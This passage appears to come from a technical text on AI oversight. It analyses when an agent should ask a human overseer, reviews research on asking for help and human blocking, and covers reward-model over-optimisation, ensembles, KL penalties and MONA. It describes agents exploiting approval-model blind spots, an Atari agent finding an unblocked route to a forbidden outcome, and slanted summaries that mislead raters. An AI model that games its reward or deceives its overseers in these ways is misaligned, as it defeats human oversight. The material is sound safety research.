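For each proposed action, the agent can go ahead, hold back, or ask the overseer. Let q be the approval model's estimate of the chance that the overseer would disapprove. Let L be the loss from carrying out an action the overseer would reject (M in the earlier examples), B the loss from a false block, and c the cost of a query. Assume for now that the overseer answers at once and is always right. Going ahead then has an expected loss of qL, blocking has an expected loss of (1 − q)B, and asking costs c. The agent should ask when

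min(qL, (1 − q)B) > c

Suppose L is $100, B is $2 and c is $0.50, the cost of thirty seconds of work by someone paid $60 an hour. Going ahead then costs more than a query on average when q is above 0.5/100, or 0.005. Blocking costs more than a query on average when 1 − q is above 0.5/2, which means q is below 0.75. The agent should therefore go ahead when the chance of disapproval is under 0.5%, ask when it is between 0.5% and 75%, and block when it is above 75%.

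A query saves the most when going ahead and blocking have the same expected cost, which happens at q = B/(L + B), or about 2%. Either choice then costs $1.96 on average, so the agent should never ask if a query costs more than that. In general, the most a query can save is LB/(L + B), which is always less than B, the cost of a false block. This is true however large the possible loss L is, because the agent can always avoid that loss by blocking.

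For the $20,000 invoice in the last section, where a needless delay cost $100, the agent should ask whenever q is between 0.0025% and 99.5%. In practice, it should ask about every such invoice.

The gate in the running example blocks 288 actions a day, about 31% of them correctly, and allows 9,712, of which about 0.1% are bad. If the model's estimates match these rates, the agent should ask about all 288 blocked actions and none of the others. Those queries cost $144 a day and prevent 198 false blocks that would have cost $396. The ten missed disapprovals still cost $1,000 a day, but asking about all 9,712 allowed actions to prevent them would cost $4,856.

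The overseer has time for only 100 of the 288. Real estimates would vary from action to action, so the developer could raise c until only 100 actions a day passed the test. The value of c would then reflect the scarcity of the overseer's time as well as their wage.

All of this relies on calibrated estimates. If the model gives a 0.3% chance of disapproval to actions that the overseer would reject 3% of the time, the agent goes ahead without asking, at an expected loss of $3 each. The developer therefore still needs some random queries, even though under the rule, most of them would not be worth their cost.

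### An overseer who misses things

Now let the overseer catch only a share h of the bad actions, while still approving all the good ones. When the overseer wrongly says yes, the agent carries out the bad action, so asking has an expected cost of

c + q(1 − h)L

This is lower than the cost of going ahead when q is above c/(hL), and lower than the cost of blocking when q is below (B − c)/((1 − h)L + B). With the same losses as before:

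| Share of bad actions the overseer catches | Ask when q is between |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.5% and 75% |
| 90% | 0.56% and 12.5% |
| 50% | 1.0% and 2.9% |
| 13.6% | never |

The last row uses the catch rate of human approvers of a coding agent's actions. Asking costs less than going ahead only when q is above 3.7%, and less than blocking only when q is below 1.7%, so asking is never the cheapest option. At q = 2%, going ahead costs $2.00, blocking costs $1.96 and asking costs $2.23.

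The two conditions leave room for a query only if

h > c(L + B)/(LB)

which is 25.5% here. At a catch rate of 13.6%, a query would have to cost less than $0.27, or about 16 seconds of the overseer's time, before it could be worth making. The losses matter too. If a false block cost $20 instead of $2, the same inattentive overseer would be worth asking whenever q was between 3.7% and 18%.

The rule for when to ask changes a lot even if the overseer misses only one bad action in ten. If an action has a 40% chance of disapproval, the agent should ask a perfect overseer about it. With this overseer, asking costs $4.50 and blocking costs $1.20, so the agent should block the action. When the overseer sometimes approves bad actions, the agent should often block the most suspicious ones instead of asking about them.

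### What the rule leaves out

The rule counts an answer's value only for the current action, although the approval model also learns from it. Suppose the model estimates a 0.3% chance that the overseer would disapprove of sharing a particular calendar. The expected loss is $0.30, so a $0.50 query isn't worthwhile. But if the same question will come up 20 more times and one answer would settle them all, asking avoids an expected loss of about $6. This holds only if the uncertainty is about that kind of action in general. If the overseer's answer depends on the details of each case, the next case will be just as uncertain.

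Waiting for an answer also has a cost. If a late reply to a customer loses $1.50 in goodwill, asking first costs $2.00 in total, which is above the $1.96 ceiling, so the agent should decide for itself. It can still send the case to the overseer afterwards, so that the judgment can be used to train the model.

Fatigue is harder to deal with because each query makes the others less reliable. Suppose that 10% of the queried actions are bad, and that an overseer who gets n queries a day catches a share 1 − n/400 of them. With 100 queries they catch 7.5 bad actions, and with 200 they catch 10. With 300 they catch 7.5 again, for three times the work. These numbers are invented, but whenever attention falls quickly enough, there is a point beyond which asking more catches less. A developer who applies the rule to one action at a time will miss this, because the rule assumes that h stays the same.

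### Paying to see the reward

The value of an answer for later decisions is difficult to calculate. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, a paper first presented at a workshop in 2016, studied it in a simple setting. An agent repeatedly chooses among several options, each of which gives a random reward with a fixed but unknown average. The agent receives the reward every time, but sees how large it was only if it pays c. It wants to minimise its regret,

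expected sum over n rounds of (μ* − Rₜ + cQₜ)

where μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent paid to look and 0 otherwise.

In the worst case, regret grows in proportion to n^(2/3) when each query carries a penalty c, but only n^(1/2) when queries carry no penalty. The gap arises because two nearly equal options are hard to tell apart. Without a penalty, an agent loses little while it tries them both, but with one, it loses c on every query. A rough calculation explains the exponent 2/3. After m queries, the agent can still be wrong by about 1/√m per round, so over n rounds it loses about cm on queries and n/√m on mistakes. The total is smallest when m is proportional to (n/c)^(2/3). An agent that runs for 1,000 times as long should therefore make about 100 times as many queries, which lowers its query rate by a factor of ten.

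Suppose the office overseer approves of one email template 90% of the time and another 88% of the time. Telling them apart with reasonable confidence takes about 2,000 judgments of each, and those 4,000 queries cost $2,000 at $0.50 each. If each disapproved email costs $1, choosing the better template saves an average of two cents per email, so the firm would have to send 100,000 emails to recover the cost of the queries.

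Krueger and colleagues also show that the best strategy is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If a query isn't worthwhile now, it won't be later, because the agent will know no more and will have less time left to use the answer. But an agent that considers one query at a time stops too early, because a single answer rarely changes which option looks best. Their method instead estimates how many answers it would take to change that, and keeps asking while the total cost of those queries is less than some multiple of the expected loss from committing now. In simulations with 10,000 rounds, this never quite beat the other methods, but it performed more reliably across high and moderate query costs.

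When actions lead from one situation to another, some rewards aren't worth knowing. Every chess game starts from the same position, so knowing that position's value can't affect any choice. *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Schulze and Evans, 2018) introduces an environment shaped like a long Y, where the agent makes its only real choice at the end and should query only the last two positions. If the path forks at the start instead, every later reward bears on the choice, so the agent should query everywhere. Schulze and Evans relate the general problem to planning in which the agent's knowledge is part of the situation, so that it can consider what it would do after each possible answer.

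The advice to stop asking permanently depends on the average rewards staying fixed. An overseer's standards change, and an agent that has stopped asking won't detect the change. The analysis also assumes that answers arrive immediately. It adds up losses, so one disaster counts the same as many small mistakes with the same total loss.

### An imitator that asks less and less

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) aims instead for an agent that does nothing its demonstrator would be very unlikely to do, even in an environment that never resets. The agent keeps many possible models of the demonstrator, with a probability for each. It sets its probability of taking each action to the lowest that any of the most probable models assigns. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the agent asks the demonstrator to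 choose.

Suppose two models remain plausible for an unpaid invoice. One gives a 70% chance that the demonstrator sends a reminder and a 30% chance that they phone. The other gives 60% to the reminder, 10% to the phone call and 30% to a legal threat. The agent sends a reminder with probability 60%, phones with probability 10% and asks with probability 30%. It never threatens legal action on its own, because one of the plausible models gives that action zero probability.

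Write θₜ for the probability of a query at step t, w for the prior probability of the true model, |A| for the number of actions, and α for a setting that determines how many models the agent takes seriously. A smaller α includes more of them. The first theorem is

expected sum of θₜ³ over all time ≤ |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12)

Because the sum is finite, the query probability must fall towards zero, although the total number of queries can still be infinite. A second theorem shows that the true model always stays among those taken seriously with probability at least 1 − α/w. If it does, the agent's choices converge on the demonstrator's, and events that would be extremely unlikely with the demonstrator in charge remain unlikely with the agent in charge.

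The paper illustrates this with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. The imitator had about half a million possible models to choose from. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it made about 487 queries per run on average, and no client quit. Since a client wants a restaurant in only three steps out of eight, it queried roughly 4% of the real requests.

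The theorems guarantee far less than the example shows. The example has 17 actions and α = 10⁻¹⁴, so with equal prior probabilities the first bound, on the sum of θₜ³, is about 2 × 10⁵⁰. Over 32,768 steps that sum can't exceed 32,768, even if the agent asks every time. With these numbers, the bound on unlikely events is informative only if the demonstrator's chance of causing the event is below one in a number with more than 10¹⁶ digits. The good behaviour in the example is evidence for the method, but the proof doesn't explain it.

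The proof also requires the true demonstrator to be among the models, which Cohen and colleagues admit is often infeasible. If no model is right, all the plausible ones may predict the same wrong action, and the agent then takes it without asking. The paper also gives no general guidance on choosing α, which should be well below w, because w is unknown.

#### How the queries grow

In the LessWrong comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a post announcing the paper, Christiano asked how many queries such a method must need. He imagined N models of a person, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, which nobody knows in advance, all the bad models recommend the same catastrophe. On every other decision, all but one of the bad models are right, and the last one claims that the correct action would be catastrophic. The models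 therefore disagree on every decision, so the agent has to ask every time. The number of queries then grows like 1/w, where w is the prior probability given to the correct model. Ordinary prediction usually needs only about log(1/w), and Christiano thought w for a real person was probably below 2^(−10^14).

Cohen agreed that the number of queries could not grow more slowly than this in the worst case, and said that his own bound was worse. But he called the situation "pretty preposterous", arguing that most wrong models would make mistakes early. Each answer would then rule out a large share of them, and the number of queries would grow logarithmically, at least for a while.

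Christiano also thought the agent would need at least about 1/ε queries to keep the chance of catastrophe within (1 + ε) times the demonstrator's own. Cutting the extra risk to a tenth would then take ten times as many queries. The same proportion applies to finding rare errors by random sampling.

Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, sketched a method that avoids some of this cost. She assumed that treacherous models, which predict well until a wrong answer would do the most damage, have a total prior probability of at most v. The agent follows the majority if its lead is greater than v or if no model disagrees, and asks otherwise. At first each query rules out about half of the remaining probability, and later each rules out at least one model. This takes roughly

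log(1/v) + v/w

queries. With v = 1% and w = 0.1%, that is about seven queries followed by about ten. Tolerated risk doesn't appear in the formula because Kosoy assumes that a prediction is safe if the treacherous models couldn't have changed it.

Christiano accepted that this settled the question for a deterministic person and this kind of predictor, but he worried about the ratio v/w. He gave significant probability to a ratio of 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would make the method useless. Kosoy was more optimistic. The number of queries therefore depends on whether treacherous models are simpler, and so more probable in advance, than an accurate model of a person. Nobody in the exchange had a way to measure that.

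### Asking for help before a catastrophe

In their paper on avoiding catastrophe, Plaut and colleagues don't use this kind of prior. At each of T steps, their agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. Each action has some chance of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of those chances. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own. A product is a stricter test than an average because a single action with no chance of avoiding catastrophe brings the score to zero.

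Their first theorem shows that if the agent's query rate falls to zero as T grows, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that it almost certainly causes a catastrophe even if the mentor never would. Suppose that a million emails fall evenly into 10,000 kinds, and that the right answer for one kind reveals nothing about the others. An agent that asks 1,000 questions has to guess on at least 9,000 kinds and gets half of them wrong, which gives about 450,000 wrong answers. In the paper's construction with these numbers, each wrong answer carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, so the agent has a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

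To get a positive result, the researchers assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn by ordinary means. They also assume what they call local generalisation, which means that if the mentor would take an action in one situation, taking it in a similar situation adds a risk of at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.

Their algorithm asks for two reasons:

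1. At random, with a small fixed probability. The answers change the weights on the candidate policies, which limits how many mistakes the agent makes.
2. Whenever the situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent now proposes. This limits how bad any single mistake can be.

With n features describing each situation, and leaving out logarithms and constants, the regret is at most T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the number of queries at most T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)). Both the regret and the query rate go to zero, but very slowly. Halving the bound on the query rate takes a run 64 times as long with one feature, and about 4 trillion times as long with ten. The theorem shows that safe learning with less and less frequent queries is possible in principle, but an office email has far more than ten relevant features, so the firm can't use the bound to plan how many queries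 it will need.

Without the assumption of local generalisation, the agent might have to make no mistakes at all, which the paper proves can be impossible even when the policy class is simple. The assumption is also easy to violate by accident. Two payment requests may differ by only one digit in the account number, but the second may pay a fraudster. The agent will ask about the second only if its measure of similarity treats that digit as a big difference.

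The mentor's reliability matters just as much. The agent does nearly as well as its mentor, which provides little safety if the mentor catches only 13.6% of bad actions. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

An agent could satisfy this theorem by being safe but useless, provided its mentor was too. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that also have to earn reward. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and then acts independently. An agent that ruins the firm on the first day is therefore compared with a mentor whose firm is still running. Many earlier guarantees compare the two only in the situations the agent reaches, so an agent that has ruined the firm can count as a success as long as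 it acts as well as possible afterwards.

Under the new theorem, the agent's average shortfall per step and its query rate can both go to zero, even when some actions are irreversible and the agent never meets the same situation twice. Earlier results of this kind that relied on outside help assumed a finite number of situations, so the agent could eventually ask about every one. The new proof still requires local generalisation and a known class of policies, and its bound gets much worse as the number of features grows. With ten features, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes a run about 4 million times as long.

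### What human blocking cost in the Atari experiments

*Trial without Error* estimated how much human work it takes to train an approval model. A person spent about four hours blocking an Atari agent's catastrophic actions, and then a classifier trained on those decisions took over. A safe action replaced each blocked one, and the agent received a penalty. The researchers set the classifier's threshold low so that it would rarely miss a catastrophe.

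The researchers defined the catastrophes themselves. The classifier always blocked the simple ones, which were moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong and shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders. The Pong classifier also worked on other agents without new labels, including one the researchers had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Several agents can therefore share one set of labels, which reduces the number of queries needed per agent.

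The researchers compared blocking catastrophes with only penalising them. In all three games, the penalised agents went on causing catastrophes. In Pong, this seemed to happen because agents that had learned to avoid the forbidden zone gradually forgot the penalty and had to re-enter the zone to relearn it. So a developer can't assume that a well-trained policy will make the gate unnecessary.

Road Runner was harder because the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, which agents often do on purpose, since replaying that level earns more points than struggling with the next one. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found another. It ran along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited for the Coyote to kill it, which the classifier failed to block. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in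 the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier. Deaths fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001, compared with 0.005 without oversight.

To estimate the labour for other tasks, they used the formula

human time = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per judgment, N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs to see, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which comes to a little over four hours. But ρ was low only because the agent was still incompetent. Once it had learned to avoid the forbidden zone, ρ rose to about 100,000. Starting with an agent that good would have taken 110 days of continuous labelling. For the game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, they estimated at least a year.

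So the better an agent behaves, the longer it takes to collect each example of bad behaviour. For the office agent, t is 30 seconds and ρ is 100 with random queries, so collecting 120 rejections takes 100 hours. If the developer draws queries from the blocked actions instead, ρ falls to about 3.2 and the same number takes just over three hours, but those rejections only cover the kinds of mistake the gate already blocks.

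The researchers proposed letting the human rest while the agent is in familiar situations. They warned that whatever decides when to call the human must have no false negatives, because it has to block every new kind of catastrophe or make sure someone is watching. The theorems of Plaut and colleagues meet this very demanding condition only approximately, by assuming that danger always looks unfamiliar. *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (2019) tried to reduce the human labour by having the agent learn a model of its environment.

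In most current robotics systems, according to *UniIntervene++* (2026), an operator still monitors the robot, decides when to step in and supplies the correction. The paper instead trains a second agent alongside the robot's policy to decide when to step in, what correction to make and when to hand back control. A person can still take over in an emergency. This takes less of a person's attention, but the person now has to notice errors in two learned systems instead of one.

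### When more labels stop paying

A developer can estimate how many judgments to buy by measuring how quickly additional judgments improve the gate. The developer sets aside some existing judgments for testing, trains the approval model on a quarter of the rest, then half, then all of them, and measures each version's errors on the test judgments.

The office gate's errors cost $1,396 a day if it blocks without asking, made up of $1,000 for missed disapprovals and $396 for false blocks. Suppose the developer has 3,000 judgments and finds that each doubling has cut this cost by 20%. If the trend continues:

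| Increase in judgments | Cost of the extra judgments | Saving per day | Days to recover the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 6,000 | $1,500 | $279 | 5 |
| 6,000 to 12,000 | $3,000 | $223 | 13 |
| 12,000 to 24,000 | $6,000 | $179 | 34 |
| 24,000 to 48,000 | $12,000 | $143 | 84 |

With each doubling of the number of judgments, it takes two and a half times as long for the errors prevented to make up for the extra queries. For an agent that will run for a year, the first doubling is obviously worthwhile, but the last probably isn't, because collecting the judgments at 100 queries a day would take eight months, and the agent's work will have changed by then.

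The 20% figure is invented, and real curves differ widely between tasks. In the 2026 experiment by Kazantzidis and colleagues, five hundred answers clearly improved the simulated car's driving, while the mathematics model that Duan and colleagues trained in 2025 used about 50,000 labels. Those labels did not test human judgment, so they provide little evidence of how much an overseer's time would help.

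The Road Runner result suggests checking the labels before collecting more. Twenty minutes of corrections cut the death rate by a factor of 20. If each doubling of the number of judgments brings a 20% improvement, the office developer would need more than 13 doublings, or over 24 million judgments, to do as well.

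## How optimising against the model separates it from the overseer

An approval model can do well on every test judgment and still mislead an agent that chooses actions by its scores. Those judgments cover actions the agent took before it began using the scores. The scores then lead it to take different actions, favouring those the model overrates. If this goes far enough, the score keeps rising while the overseer's real approval falls, which is called over-optimisation.

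Take the emails that the office agent sends to customers who haven't paid. The model and the overseer come apart in four steps.

1. **Fit.** The developer fits the model to the overseer's judgments of emails written by the current policy. Most are two paragraphs long, and the overseer preferred the politer ones, so the model gives politeness a high score.
2. **Optimise.** A training algorithm adjusts the policy to write emails that score higher. The emails get politer, and at first the overseer likes them better too.
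3. **Move.** Soon the policy is writing five paragraphs of thanks. The overseer has never judged an email like that, so its score is an extrapolation from much shorter ones. Researchers call this distribution shift. The agent causes it, so it happens even if the customers and the overseer stay exactly the same.
4. **Select.** Some of these extrapolations are too high and others too low. Training reinforces the emails with high scores, so most of the errors that survive are overestimates. The final policy thanks the customer at length and forgets to mention the invoice.

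### The best of 100 drafts

Selection creates a gap between the model's score and the overseer's approval even without distribution shift. Suppose the agent writes 100 drafts of an email. The true approval V of each draft comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the model's error X comes independently from the same distribution. The agent sees only the model's score, U = V + X, and sends the draft with the highest score.

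The highest of 100 standard normal draws is 2.51 on average. U has a variance of 2, so the best score averages 2.51 × √2, or 3.55. For normal distributions centred on zero, the expected true approval of a draft with score u is

E[V | U = u] = u × Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

The two variances are equal here, so the chosen draft's expected score is half true approval (1.77) and half error (1.77). The model's errors average zero over all the drafts, so the bias comes from the agent choosing the draft with the highest score.

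Choosing by score is still worthwhile in this case. A random draft has an expected approval of 0, and choosing with a perfect model would raise that to 2.51. The gap widens with more drafts, but true approval also keeps rising, so over-optimisation can't occur under these assumptions.

### Rare, large errors

Now suppose the model also adds 20 to the score of any draft containing a certain phrase, which appears in one draft in 1,000 and doesn't affect the overseer's judgment. This raises the average score by only 0.02, so a test on random drafts would hardly reveal it.

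| Drafts | Score, normal errors | Approval, normal errors | Score, with blind spot | Approval, with blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 2.35 | 1.08 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 5.11 | 1.61 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 14.58 | 0.97 |

The chance that at least one draft contains the phrase is 10% with 100 drafts and 63% with 1,000. If any drafts contain it, one of them is almost always selected. Between 100 and 1,000 drafts, the score nearly triples while true approval falls by 40%.

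In this example all the large errors are the same size. The result can be worse if errors come in every size, because the agent then picks the draft with the largest error, almost regardless of its quality. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a version of this for heavy-tailed errors, where the chance of an error larger than x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose the agent accepts only actions that score above a threshold, errors are independent of true approval, and errors have much heavier tails than approval. As the threshold rises, the expected approval of the accepted actions falls back to that of an action chosen at random. If the errors have light enough tails and approval has no upper limit, expected approval instead rises without limit.

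To see which kind of errors real models make, Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models (here, approval models that score a whole reply) gave to random text and, in one case, also to text written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked light-tailed, although one set was ambiguous. This is mildly reassuring, but light-tailed scores are only indirect evidence about errors, and Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. A yes-or-no model has bounded outputs, so its errors can't be heavy-tailed, though it can still be confidently wrong.

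### The scaling curves

Measuring over-optimisation requires the overseer's verdict on a huge number of actions, which costs too much with people. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI replaced the people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They trained much smaller reward models on the gold model's comparisons of pairs of replies. They then optimised a language model against a small reward model and checked the result with the gold one.

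They measured how far the policy had moved by its KL divergence from the initial policy π₀:

KL = Σ π(a) log(π(a) / π₀(a))

The sum is over all possible replies a, and KL is measured in nats. KL is zero if the two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy puts more probability on replies that the old one rarely gave. Picking the best of n drafts gives a KL of log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for 100 drafts.

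With d for the square root of the KL, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best of n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its data, and differ between the two methods. With both, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL. If the peak came at 100 drafts, it would take about 5 million drafts to lose the whole gain. Reinforcement learning can pass its peak much more easily, since each update starts from the last and the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of updates. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using results for up to 1,000 drafts, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

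Gao and colleagues link α partly to the kind of selection in the normal example, which makes the score exceed true approval without lowering approval. They attribute most of β to distribution shift. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α fitted every size, while β fell smoothly as the model grew, so the peak came later and higher. More data also helped, but models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Larger models seemed to need just as many, although other internal results reportedly contradicted this. Quadrupling the data helped substantially, but training on the same data four times made no difference. A larger policy gained less from the optimisation but peaked at about the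 same KL.

These results are from 2022 and cover small models, and the gold model is a convenient overseer because its judgments aren't affected by fatigue and are correct by definition. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. So skipping the separate reward model doesn't avoid the problem.

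### How much optimisation the labels can support

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the agent chooses a reply using M comparisons and a KL of at most K. Its average gain over the initial policy is then at most

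σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the share of all possible replies that are relevant to any one request. The logarithm appears because M comparisons can involve at most 2M different replies, of which about 2pM are relevant to the request at hand. The best of m normal draws is only about √(2 log m) standard deviations above average, so even a perfect ranking of those replies has limited value.

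This gives a rough guide to how far to optimise. Once K reaches about log(pM), the labels provide no more useful information, and further optimisation risks exploiting the model's errors. Suppose the office developer has 3,000 comparisons and 1% of replies are relevant to a typical email. The limit is then 4.1 nats, roughly equivalent to choosing the best of 165 drafts. With 48,000 comparisons, the ceiling on the gain would be only 29% higher.

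To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that each reward model could reach by picking among up to 8,192 replies. For the smallest model, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to show which is correct. For the larger models, √(log M) fit better when the labels had no noise.

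The evidence that the gains flatten out is therefore strong, but the exact formula is less certain. None of the labels came from people. The researchers also chose all the pairs in advance, so neither the theory nor the experiment covers a developer who keeps collecting labels as the policy changes.

### Fresh labels on the current policy

Collecting new labels is the most direct remedy for distribution shift, because the overseer then judges the kinds of action that the agent has started to take. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the agent moved on to behaviour the model had never seen. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much repeated labelling should help. If training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each stage, the final gold score rises by

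β d log k

Going from one stage to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the experiment for four rounds. In each round, a gold model compared pairs of the latest policy's replies to 1,000 instructions. The researchers then trained a new reward model and optimised a policy against it. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the KL passed about 200 nats. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL, provided the researchers restarted the policy from its original version each time. The improvements faded after about three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimisation remained after four with every version of the method.

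Training each new reward model on all the labels from every round worked best. This gave the final model four times as much data, but the freshness of the labels also helped, since a model trained only on the latest 1,000 comparisons avoided the collapse too.

Restarting the policy mattered even more. When the researchers continued training the policy from the previous round, it over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered, even with new reward models. After prolonged training, its replies varied too little for it to explore alternatives. An office developer who notices five-paragraph thank-you notes should therefore retrain from an earlier policy and also ask the overseer about the notes.

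Pooling old and new labels was safe in this experiment because the gold model's standards never changed, but a real overseer's standards can change. Labelling also takes time. At 100 judgments a day, the office overseer needs ten days for a round of 1,000, and in that time a training run could easily move the policy well beyond the last batch of labels. The developer has to slow training to the pace of labelling or accept that the approval model will be out of date for most of the run.

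### Several models and pessimistic scores

Another remedy is to train several reward models and distrust actions on which they disagree. Suppose three models give one draft scores of 3, 3 and 3, and another draft 6, 5 and 1. The average favours the second draft, by 4 to 3. A pessimistic rule that takes the lowest score favours the first, by 3 to 1. Subtracting half the variance from the average also favours the first, by 3 to 1.67.

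In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested these rules with five models and a gold model as overseer. They also flipped 25% of the labels, because human raters often disagree at about that rate. When the agent picked the best of up to 12,500 replies, both pessimistic rules avoided over-optimisation, but averaging did not when the labels were noisy. With noisy labels, an ensemble improved the final gold score by up to about 75% over a single model. In reinforcement learning, the pessimistic rules reduced over-optimisation but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty.

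An ensemble can't correct an error that all its members share. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found several ways of exploiting reward models that still worked on ensembles for this reason. Ensembles did somewhat better when their members had been trained separately from the start, on general text, rather than only in the final stage of learning from comparisons.

In the normal example, shared errors limit how much averaging several models helps. Suppose five models each have an error variance of 1, half of it shared by all five. Averaging them reduces the error variance to 0.6, which raises the expected true approval of the top-scoring of 100 drafts from 1.77 with one model to 1.98. Averaging infinitely many such models would raise it only to 2.05. If the errors were completely independent, five models would reach 2.29.

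Wolf and colleagues gained less from ensembles than Coste and colleagues did. They combined the reward models from successive rounds. With their smallest models, neither averaging the scores nor averaging the weights did much better than using the newest model alone. With reward models about twice the size, ensembles and lowest-score rules did nearly as well as pooling all the labels. Pooling was simpler and at least as good, so a developer should probably try it first.

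Pessimism also tends to keep an office agent to what the overseer has already seen, because the agent always uses the lowest score and the models' scores differ most on unfamiliar actions. Some of those actions are exactly what a new client needs. Asking the overseer to judge some of the actions on which the scores differ provides useful labels.

### Staying close to a reference policy

Developers commonly subtract a penalty for moving away from the initial policy, so that training maximises

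score − λ × KL

with λ setting the strength of the penalty. This keeps the agent nearer to actions the overseer has judged. But Gao and colleagues found that, at any given KL, the penalty didn't improve the gold score. It only made training settle sooner, much as stopping early would have done. They warned that this result might depend on their settings. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation with a single model noticeably reduced performance. Combined with a pessimistic ensemble, a penalty one-twentieth as strong was enough, and performance didn't suffer.

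A limit on KL also does little to prevent rare, harmful actions. Suppose the original office policy wires money to an unverified account once in a million actions, or about once in 100 days. Raising that to once in 100 actions, or 100 times a day, adds only 0.08 nats of KL per action. Picking the best of 100 drafts adds 3.6 nats, so a limit loose enough to allow useful selection would also allow the more frequent transfers.

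Kwa and colleagues prove an extreme case of this. If scores under the original policy are heavy-tailed, the agent can get an arbitrarily high average score at almost zero KL by very occasionally taking an action with an enormous score and behaving normally the rest of the time. True approval then stays about where it started. The proof shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. When the researchers searched for high-scoring text in one reward model, they found none good enough to exploit in this way. Using the best text they found 1% of the time would have required a KL of over 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

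It makes more sense to use the KL limit as a stopping rule and to set it using the overseer's judgments. The developer can save several versions of the policy during training and have the overseer rate a random sample of actions from each. In the blind-spot example, 100 ratings per version would be enough to show that approval fell between 100 drafts and 1,000. A catastrophe that happens once in 10,000 actions would still need its own rule or gate.

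### Optimising one step at a time

An agent that plans over several steps has a further way to exploit an approval model, because it can take an action now that makes the model overrate a later one. MONA, the Google DeepMind method from January 2025, removes the reward for doing this. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each situation s, training aims for

chosen action = the a that maximises r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

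where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The agent can still carry out long tasks, but the foresight comes from the overseer.

Suppose the office agent summarises the bids from three suppliers and then recommends one. The approval model scores the recommendation using the summary. An honest summary scores 0.8, and the recommendation based on it scores 0.6. A slanted summary scores only 0.7, but it makes the recommendation look better, which raises the recommendation's score to 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the slanted summary, with a total of 1.6 against 1.4. MONA trains the summary step on the summary's score alone, so it favours the honest summary. This works even if nobody discovers the purpose of the slant, as long as the slanted summary doesn't look better to the overseer than the honest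 one.

If the slanted summary does look better, and scores 0.85, MONA trains the agent to write it. MONA does nothing to prevent this single-step exploit. The arithmetic of the best of 100 drafts also applies at every step, so over-optimisation within a step is as much of a problem as before. Farquhar and colleagues prove that when the agent chooses an action, MONA gives it no incentive to influence later situations or rewards, but it still has an incentive to influence the approval of that action, for example by misleading the person who rates it.

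#### What the three experiments add

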